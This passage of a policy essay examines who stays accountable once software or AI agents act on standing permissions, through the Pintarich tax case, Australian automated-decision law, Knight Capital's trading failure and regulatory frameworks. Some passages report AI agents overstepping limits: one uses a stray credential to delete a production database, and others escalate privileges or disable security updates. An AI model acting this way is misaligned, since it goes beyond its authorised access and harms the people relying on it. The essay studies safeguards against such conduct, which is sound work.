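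Task-specific authorisation would prevent the landowner's AI agent from selling a second field or emptying a bank account. It would not stop the June sale, because selling this field was the task. Revocation would stop the sale only if the owner heard about the oil in time and remembered the agent. Zhang and Xu's proposal thus leaves the principal to notice the change, which is the human agent's job under section 3.09.

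### Building an agent that notices and asks

An engineer might reply that a capable AI agent could search for recent news about the field before signing, find the oil report and send the owner a question. Current language models can do this, and software can run the search before every signature, whereas a busy human agent may go a month without reading the news. Kolt describes research on "humble" agents, which developers train to be uncertain about the principal's goals so that they are more likely to ask. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise finds that lawyers and computer scientists both have well-developed ways of handling incomplete instructions, though it argues that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and the interests of outsiders.

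The reply is convincing in the oil field case, where the news is public and the sum is easily large enough to justify a phone call. It is weaker in the hinge case, because the company had never recorded the dispute, so no search would have found it.

An agent that can ask its principal may still fail to do so, as the PocketOS agent did. One incident does not show how often this happens, and developers can train agents to do better. They still have to decide how unsure an agent should be before it asks, because too many questions would wear the principal out.

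Developers could avoid some of that judgement by making permissions end automatically. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes access rights that last only while the agent continues to meet measures of trust. This condition is easy to check, like the old rules on marriage and war. But an oil discovery changes the land's value without changing the agent's trustworthiness, so the permission would continue. A condition tied to the land would work better, such as stopping the agent if a new valuation exceeds the asking price by a fifth, but somebody would have to think of it when granting the permission.

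The law would also treat an AI agent's failure to notice the newspaper report as a malfunction and leave the owner with the loss, whereas a human agent who missed it would probably have breached a duty. Kolt suggests adapting the rule that makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising a human agent. An outsider harmed by the sale could then ask why the owner or developer had left out a news check. If the agent does ask the owner before selling, the owner can answer in June knowing about the oil report, and a decision to sell anyway would be the owner's own.

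## The Pintarich tax case and laws that treat computer output as an official's decision

A contract can bind a landowner even if no person considered the sale, but a citizen can lose the benefit of an apparent government decision because no official considered the matter. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer lost in the Federal Court of Australia because no official had considered his request, although the tax office had sent him a letter that appeared to grant it. The case concerns a computer template rather than an AI agent, but the judges had to settle whether a decision can exist when nobody has made up their mind.

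### The tax office's letter

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which roughly $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone in early December and seem to have understood their agreement differently. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in his note that he had asked for the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich wanted the terms in writing so that he could show them to his bank.

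Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced a letter dated 8 December. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. He could not explain afterwards how it came to include the sentence about interest, and said that there were "hundreds of template letters around".

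Pintarich's bank lent him the money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The sum was about $318,000 less than he had owed in November. When his accountant asked about the letter in February, Celantano replied that the office was still reviewing the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of it and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In 2016 it cancelled part of the interest, partly because its mistaken figure had led him to borrow. It also pointed out that its account statements in December and January had shown the interest still growing.

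### Whether anyone had decided

Pintarich argued that in December 2014 the tax office had used its power to cancel the interest, and could not use it again in 2016 to reach a different answer. The office replied that it had not made any decision about the interest in December 2014.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle both the tax and the interest. He still lost, because in their view a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter could serve as the manifestation, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not believe he was allowed to cancel it, because he thought an internal policy limited officers at his level to $75,000. His legal authority had no such limit, so he, like Crane with his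 token, had wider permission than he knew.

The majority took their test from a case about a refugee tribunal member who had plainly reached a conclusion. The dispute in that case was about when the conclusion became final. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue. In another case, a council had received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day, and the court held that by granting one, the council had also refused the other, even if nobody had thought about refusing it. The majority distinguished that case because it concerned the right to a review. They conceded that the result for Pintarich might seem unfair, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

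Justice Kerr dissented. Kerr thought it was enough that an official with authority had done something in the normal course of the agency's work that outsiders would understand as a decision. The tax office would have been in the same position if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it. A court order is a decision even when its wording fails to express what the judge meant, and although the court can correct the order, it cannot deny having made it. Kerr also noted that the bank might not have lent the money if it had known that the letter had no legal effect.

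Kerr did not expect such cases to stay rare. Government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and people became involved only when someone sought a review. Kerr wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

Kerr's approach seems better suited to automation. If a court applied the majority's test literally to a fully automated process, it would find no decision, because no official had reached a conclusion. An agency could then keep the results it liked and disown the rest. The majority did not go that far. They were dealing with one power in one tax statute and an official whose evidence contradicted his own letter.

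The case also left other arguments undecided. The tax office chose not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision, which it might have been free to remake. The court refused to let Pintarich argue so late that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. These last two arguments might have served him better, and they resemble the protection that agency law gives a buyer who has not heard that an agent's authority has ended.

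### Section 6A and the missing official

The Australian parliament had already passed a law that treats a computer program's decisions about welfare payments as an official's. Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* allows the Secretary, the official who heads the department, to arrange for the use of computer programs, "under the Secretary's control", for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. A decision that the program makes "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". This wording comes from the Federal Register of Legislation's 2015 version of the Act, which is still in force. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, lists the section in its operating manual.

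Parliament added section 6A in 2001. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions.

If a program rejects a claim for a youth payment, the law treats the Secretary as having rejected it, even though the Secretary will probably never hear of it. In the furniture maker's record, a rule like this would fill the blank for who decided to pay the hinge invoice. It also gives the claimant a decision to challenge, first inside the department and then before a tribunal, and the department cannot easily reply that nobody decided anything. Because the Secretary is an office rather than a named individual, a successor takes over the responsibility, whereas the purchasing manager's successor might never learn that the grant existed.

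The rest of the record would be blank, because the Secretary knew nothing about this claim. If the claimant asks for an explanation, the department can provide the program's rules and the facts it used, which may be enough for a payment calculated by formula. But it cannot provide the Secretary's reasons, because the Secretary had none. The Secretary had a general power to stop using the program but no chance to refuse this particular outcome. It may well be that no person considers the claim unless the claimant complains and an officer reviews it.

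A similar section in tax law might not have helped Pintarich. Section 6A applies to a decision that a program makes, but the letter template only put standard sentences around some numbers, without assessing his request. The judges would still have had to consider whether that was a decision.

Newer provisions can go further. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, calls for express authority in legislation before a system makes an administrative decision under that legislation. The bill must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. This is usually a minister or the head of an agency, but OPC also accepts an entity instead of a person if the entity has its own legal personality.

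Some provisions let an official replace the computer's decision with a new one. This restores the chance to refuse, but only after the program has decided and only in cases that somebody looks at. The *National Health Act 1953*, as AustLII publishes it, also separates two roles that section 6A gives to one official. The minister may arrange for the use of a program, but the Secretary controls it. An inquiry could therefore ask the minister why the government automated the task and the Secretary how the program was running.

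### The rule against fettering discretion

Parliament often gives officials a choice, which lawyers call a discretion. Officials may adopt a policy for making that choice, but the rule against fettering discretion bars them from binding themselves in advance so tightly that they can no longer consider an individual case.

The classic illustration is British Oxygen v Minister of Technology, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and applied for government investment grants. The ministry had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. The Lords held that it could have such a policy, and even something close to a fixed rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because the ministry had listened to its case.

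The $75,000 limit that Celantano believed applied would probably pass this test, because he sent larger requests to a senior officer, who could still grant them. A program that rejected every request above $75,000, with nobody able to consider exceptions, would probably fail, because the tax statute allows the office to cancel interest in "special circumstances" and nobody can list all of those beforehand.

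If a public official had held a statutory discretion over the furniture maker's invoices, the March instructions would also have been risky, because they left nobody to consider a dispute that arose later. A private company spending its own money has no equivalent duty and can commit itself as rigidly as it likes. It could still make sure that a supplier or an employee can reach someone with the power to make an exception.

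A current Australian example involves an automated tool that determines support packages for older people. In Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the independent MP Kate Chaney complains that for most of a year, staff could not override results they believed were wrong. She says the government has since agreed to a fix, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". This would break the rule against fettering discretion if the legislation gave officials a choice about the packages, because the tool left them unable to exercise it. Officials had no discretion to fetter if the legislation made the tool's result final.

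### From fixed programs to agents

Pintarich's letter came from a template, and the Attorney-General's Department describes most federal automation as relatively simple and based on rules. None of this law developed in response to software that chooses its own steps. An official who arranges the use of a fixed program can work out beforehand what it will do with any given set of facts, and in that limited sense has considered each case in advance. The official cannot do this when an agent handles the claims, because the agent chooses its own steps.

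The majority's reasoning in Pintarich applies to an agent at least as strongly as to a template. The majority required a conclusion by somebody who held the legal power, and an agent holds none, so its own reasoning would not be the required mental process. Kerr's test is easier to satisfy because it depends on the authority behind an act and on how the act appears to outsiders. It also has a limit that would be useful for agents. In Kerr's example, nobody need treat a tax demand from a dog catcher as a decision, and the same might be true of what an agent produced if it strayed equally far from its job.

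Section 6A's phrase "computer programs" is probably broad enough to include an agent, so an agent's rejection of a claim could count as the Secretary's. The phrase "under the Secretary's control" is harder to apply. It covers a program that applies published rates, but it is less clear that it covers an agent whose supplier has replaced the underlying model, or one that finds a stray credential and uses it, as the PocketOS agent did. If a court held that the agent had acted outside the Secretary's control, the claimant could be in Pintarich's position, holding an official-looking letter when no decision had been made.

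The rule against fettering needs the most adjustment. An agent built on a language model need not be as rigid as a fixed program. It can read a letter about a long divorce, one of Pintarich's reasons for filing late, and treat the case as special. But then the agent is exercising a judgement that parliament gave to an official. OPC tells agencies to seek legal advice before they ask for a bill that automates such judgements, and warns that artificial intelligence brings further considerations. A department might let an agent grant the clear cases and pass the others to an officer, if the officer has time to read them.

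### Robodebt and the unfinished reform

A law that names an official as the decision-maker does not make the program's calculations lawful. Section 6A had been law for about fifteen years when Robodebt began. This automated scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment of supposed debts. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

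The commission made two recommendations on automation, which the Attorney-General's Department reproduces. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The second is that it consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical quality and fairness.

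Three years later, Australia still has no such framework. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department received 41 submissions and reported that respondents wanted people to be able to intervene at suitable stages (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026, the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

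Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). According to a news report on Chaney's website (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

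Automation has continued in the meantime. In October, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because its computer system was full of errors and it had failed to implement social security policy.

From 10 December 2026, organisations will have to include in their privacy policies key details of how they use automated decisions, according to *What is ADM?* (2025) by the law firm HSF Kramer. That should help people find out that a program was involved, though they cannot learn from a general privacy policy whether anyone considered their case. In November the government also proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme,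 as iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

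## Automated trading: Knight Capital and yearly certification of controls

Section 6A makes an Australian official answerable for a program's decisions, but it largely doesn't specify what the official must do to keep the program working properly. Financial regulators have been much more specific about trading software.

Trading firms met the problem early because their orders are too fast and too numerous for a person to approve one by one. If a customer wants to buy 10,000 shares, the broker's software may split the purchase into hundreds of small orders and choose the time, price and exchange for each. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays. ESMA holds that if a computer set an order's price, quantity or timing, the firm needs the controls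 required for algorithmic trading, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out. Some firms argue that this approval takes them outside the rules.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders, and the company lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

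Knight's order router received a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. One function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg, if switched on, would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

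In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

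From about 8:01 a.m. that day, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned Knight of the problem, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the reused flag started Power Peg on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg started on those too.

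Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. The losses pushed the company close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors traded at prices that Knight's error had distorted.

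Nobody at Knight decided to make these trades. Like Crane's token at PocketOS, Power Peg still worked after the job it was made for had ended. In Knight's case we know the dates. The firm had not used the function for nine years, and the change that made it dangerous was seven years old. But Power Peg was a fixed program with a fault, whereas the PocketOS agent chose what to do with the token. Knight's case is therefore good evidence about neglected permissions, but we can learn little from it about an agent's judgement.

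### Limits before each order

The SEC did not have to find a person who had decided to send the orders. It had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its first requirements from July 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through that access (SEC, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, 2010).

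The broker must have automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate an earlier order. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

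Under this arrangement, software chooses the trades, and a known person is accountable for setting limits on them and keeping those limits working, rather than for each trade. A similar rule at the furniture maker would require someone to certify the invoice limit and the matching conditions every year, even after the purchasing manager had left.

The rule requiring controls also lets a regulator act before harm occurs. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since July 2011, more than a year before the loss. This supports the view that the firm, at least, remains accountable when software acts alone. Knight could not have defended itself by pointing out that no employee wanted the trades.

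Knight had controls, but many were in the wrong place. Its systems checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had gone in. A cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

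Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The company was capable of automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups already used it for strategies that lost too much.

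### What the chief executive signed

Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The rule required the certificate to state that the controls complied, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, so the SEC found it defective. The wording was an honest drafting mistake. The chief executive had not noticed it and believed that the controls complied, as did eight senior employees who had signed similar statements beforehand.

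Correct wording would not have prevented the loss, and it would have made the certificate false, because the controls were inadequate in March too. The reviews on which the certificate was based were a more serious problem than its wording. In 2011, Knight's compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Later reviews did not address whether Knight needed controls on unused code or on the installation of new code. Staff also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

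The reviewers also relied on a written description of Knight's controls that left out important trading systems. The chief executive knew before signing that staff were still revising it. One of the omitted systems belonged to a trading desk that had left test data in use after a weekend exercise in October 2011. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million when trading resumed that Monday. Knight fixed that fault but did not examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

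A yearly signature establishes that a particular person accepted responsibility for the controls on a given date. It can also give that person a reason to ask awkward questions before signing. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing as the basis for the certificate. But the certificate is only as reliable as the testing, and Knight's case shows that nine people can sign in good faith when nobody has tested the part that later fails.

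A yearly certification also goes out of date when the system changes. A thorough review in March could have found the disconnected limits and the old code, which were already there, but not the server that Knight missed when it installed the new code four months later. Knight needed a check at the time of the change to catch that error. The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event.

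The SEC brought its case against the company, which paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The press release on the settlement, SEC (2013), describes the case as the commission's first enforcement action under the rule. The order names neither the chief executive nor the technician. The certificate showed who should answer for the controls, but only the company paid a penalty.

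### The European standards

The European Union's rules place more weight on what happens between the yearly reviews. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise the launch or substantial update of a trading algorithm. Before launch, the firm must set limits, including on the number and value of orders. It must test the software again after substantial changes, and record who made each material change, who approved it and when. With such a record, Knight's investigators would have been able to identify who carried out each step in July 2012, although the technician who missed a server might still have recorded the installation as complete.

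ESMA's briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside supplier. If the furniture maker had been a trading firm, its vendor's new model in June would probably have required a new test.

Each year the firm's risk managers must assess its algorithms, controls and approval arrangements and write a report. Internal auditors examine the report if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. No chief executive has to certify compliance personally, unlike in the United States. The regulation instead assigns particular tasks to particular people, and its preamble favours less dependence on any single person. (Some countries also place personal duties on senior managers in finance.)

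The regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. At Knight, this would have cancelled the orders still waiting, but not the trades already made. The regulation also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, which might have helped Knight sooner.

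The full briefing, which the Dutch markets regulator AFM publishes, includes a check that closely fits Knight's failure. When software splits a large order, ESMA expects the firm to add up the small orders and stop their total from exceeding the original amount. Checking each small order alone is not enough, because each can be within its limit while the total is far too large. ESMA also expects firms to have "hard blocks", which are limits that traders cannot override themselves. Firms may change these limits only through a review involving the risk and compliance departments.

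### Regulators on AI in trading

None of these rules was written for AI agents. ESMA acknowledges that the EU's trading rules do not specifically address AI, but its briefing explains how the existing duties apply. ESMA warns that many small adjustments to an AI system, each too minor to require a test, can together materially change its output. It therefore says national regulators should look at how firms deal with AI in their yearly assessments. ESMA also notes that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals on which conventional software then trades, often with no human intervention. It wants firms to consider those signals when they set their limits.

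The briefing is guidance, which ESMA (2026) described as non-binding when announcing it. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, notes that AI used for trading also does not currently count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

The Bank of England has gone further in questioning whether existing rules are enough. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, as saying that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reported that the Bank was looking at ways to halt trading when AI fails.

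Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 46% of respondents used agents that could act within defined restrictions and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents.

The committee also warned that agents at many firms might react to the same news in the same way and speed up a fall in prices or a run of withdrawals, even if each agent worked as intended. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, said trading agents might also collude. Investors could then lose money through behaviour that nobody had chosen, even if every chief executive had signed an accurate certificate.

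### Orders compared with an agent's other actions

The trading model fits other agents best when their actions have amounts that can be added up. An order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can total thousands of orders and stop at a limit it chose in advance. An organisation can set cumulative limits on a purchasing agent in much the same way. These limits suit cases like Knight's, where small orders were harmful because there were so many of them. The hinge invoice would still go through, because it was a single payment of a normal size to an approved supplier.

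Counting works less well for an agent that can take many kinds of action. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with one request, and nothing in that request indicated what the data was worth. A firm could block deletions, but it would have to anticipate every other dangerous action too. A trading order can also go wrong in many ways, but most errors show up in its price, size, timing or number.

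A broker also has the advantage of knowing where its orders leave its systems, because they pass through a limited set of connections to the exchanges. The SEC wanted Knight to check orders immediately before they reached those connections. An agent that can browse the web and pick up stray access tokens can send requests through many more routes. The service receiving a request can sometimes provide the last check instead, as Railway now does by delaying deletions.

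Mistaken trades are usually easier to put a price on and reverse than other mistaken actions. Knight could sell the shares it had bought, though at a heavy loss, while PocketOS could not buy back its bookings.

The maintenance duties are easier to apply to AI agents than the limits are. Any organisation can record who changed an agent, remove functions it no longer uses and retest it when the AI supplier replaces the model. Deciding what to test for is harder. Knight's engineers could have compared the shares a customer ordered with the shares the router bought. To catch the September problem with the furniture maker's agent, the test would have had to include a supplier whose paperwork was in order but whom the company did not want to pay.

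## What accountability rules require after an agent has been given permission

Brokers in the United States must review their trading controls every year, and their chief executives must sign a certificate. Most organisations that use AI agents have no such duty. Some come under broader accountability rules, and governments have published advice for the others. For each of these frameworks, we can ask who must know what an agent is doing six months after an organisation gives it permission to act, and who must decide that it may continue.

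### Named managers in British finance

Britain makes individual managers answer for parts of a financial firm's business. Parliament created the Senior Managers regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers personally responsible. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the firm must keep up to date. Regulators can fine managers who breach their duties.

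Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a senior manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps "to avoid the contravention occurring (or continuing)". The regulator must prove that failure. The Financial Conduct Authority's conduct rules also require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. When they delegate a responsibility, they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and "oversee the discharge of the delegated responsibility effectively".

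Suppose a British bank used an agent like the furniture maker's to pay its suppliers. In September a named executive would be responsible for the area where the agent worked and have to know enough about the agent to control it. If the previous executive had left in August, the bank would have had to take reasonable steps to pass on what the successor needed to know. The furniture maker had no such duty when its purchasing manager left.

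But nobody at the bank would have to reconsider the March permission by any particular date. The words "or continuing" refer to a breach of regulation, so they don't cover paying for broken hinges, which is only a commercial mistake. As introduced in 2016, the regime also required banks to certify every year that certain other employees were still fit for their jobs, but it had no equivalent requirement for software.

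### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has detailed oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank or select job applicants, assess people's credit or decide on public benefits. The agents at PocketOS, Amazon and the furniture maker would probably fall outside this category.

The duty in Article 14 falls mainly on providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it.

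Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A deployer must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

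A company with an applicant-ranking agent would therefore need a competent person watching it in September, with the power to intervene. The duty to suspend is the closest the two articles come to requiring a decision about whether the agent may continue, but it applies only when the company has some reason for concern. Otherwise, the agent keeps running without anyone deciding that it should.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where these are under their control. That is short for a standing permission, because a company that kept only the minimum could delete its March entries in September, when someone might still need to read them.

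These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A company that gives a hiring agent permission in December 2026 will still have no duty under either article in June 2027.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has guidance written specifically for agents. Its digital ministry announced the guidance on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the framework, issued a new version on 20 May.

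Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four things the framework asks of organisations: assess and limit the risks at the start, make humans "meaningfully accountable", put technical controls in place, and enable the people who use agents to act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do.

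*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) criticizes the framework but still credits it with calling for bounded permissions, testing and continuous monitoring. A furniture maker that followed this advice would have set a sensible limit in March and would have known in September that the agent was paying invoices. It would have noticed the hinge payment only if the person monitoring the agent had heard about the dispute.

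### NIST's questions about agents' identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists largely of questions to industry and imposes no duties.

Several of the questions concern the delay between permission and action. Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its job requires. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this to an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask whether an organisation can update an agent's authorisation when the agent gets new tools, how it should revoke an agent's keys, and how it can trace an action back to a human's authorisation. One of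 their proposals is to link each agent to a specific user. The planned project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Those responses helped shape NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, which describes problems that closely resemble those at PocketOS and Amazon. The post warns that people leave long-lived tokens unprotected in configuration files, and that an agent may "find orphaned credentials to escalate privileges". It also criticises running an agent under an employee's own account, because the agent then gets all of the employee's access and others cannot easily tell which of them acted.

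NIST is cautious about having a person approve each new request for access, since people tire of constant requests and approve them without thinking. The post mentions "flight plans" as one remedy, in which a person approves the agent's planned actions together. That would mean fewer requests, but the person would be approving the actions before the agent has seen what it will find. The gap between approval and action might be only a few minutes, which is far better than six months.

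More has followed since August. NIST (2026) announced final guidelines in September to help organisations avoid exposing their tokens to attackers, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the blog series in October. The main product is to be a practice guide with worked examples. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre in charge, still gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had "AI".)

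NIST's work so far is more useful for identifying which agent acted and whose access it used than for deciding whether the agent should keep that access. Short-lived tokens would have prevented the PocketOS deletion if Crane's had expired once he finished with the domains, but they would not have stopped the hinge payment.

### The joint guidance from six cyber agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed advice on agents' permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote it with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

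One of their scenarios closely resembles the furniture maker's case. An organisation deploys an agent to approve procurement and communicate with suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, "evaluating permissions only at initial deployment". Over time, other agents come to trust its output. Then an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access through it. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing what it had permission to do.

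In discussing design, the agencies say that if a system checks an agent's access only once, at start-up, an attacker can later exploit "a stale 'allow' decision". In their example, a company's customer support agent uses a scheduling component from another supplier. The company gives this component broad access at start-up without reviewing it thoroughly. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the stored approvals and can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

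In both scenarios an intruder causes the harm, so they have limited relevance to the September payment. A new check before each action would stop someone who should never have had access. In the furniture maker's case there was no intruder, but the manager's judgement about the supplier had become out of date.

The guidance does recognise that agents can cause harm without an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Here too the agent has permission for each step, but the person who gave the instruction wanted something else.

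#### Accountability and logs

The agencies treat accountability as a separate risk. An agent may start secondary tasks or create further agents that the operator cannot see, and it may respond differently to the same instruction at different times. In their example, several agents together approve a wrong payment. One agent plans the work, another retrieves the information and another carries out the payment, each with a narrow job. Investigators struggle to identify which component or design choice caused the error because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is unclear.

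More logging is only a partial remedy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend comprehensive records of what agents do and decide, but warn that such logs can become very large, repetitive and hard to use. The organisation also has to decide in advance which person will answer for the agent. The agencies tell organisations to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors or adverse outcomes", but do not specify what kind of person this should be or what that person has to know.

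#### Privileges and approval

Most of the advice on privileges would have helped at PocketOS. Organisations should limit an agent's access to the resources, operations and period its task requires. They should replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is done, and use just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. A central system should check every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, or pass authority to other agents without approval unless the delegation has "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The grant chains would let an investigator trace an agent's authority back to the person who first gave it.

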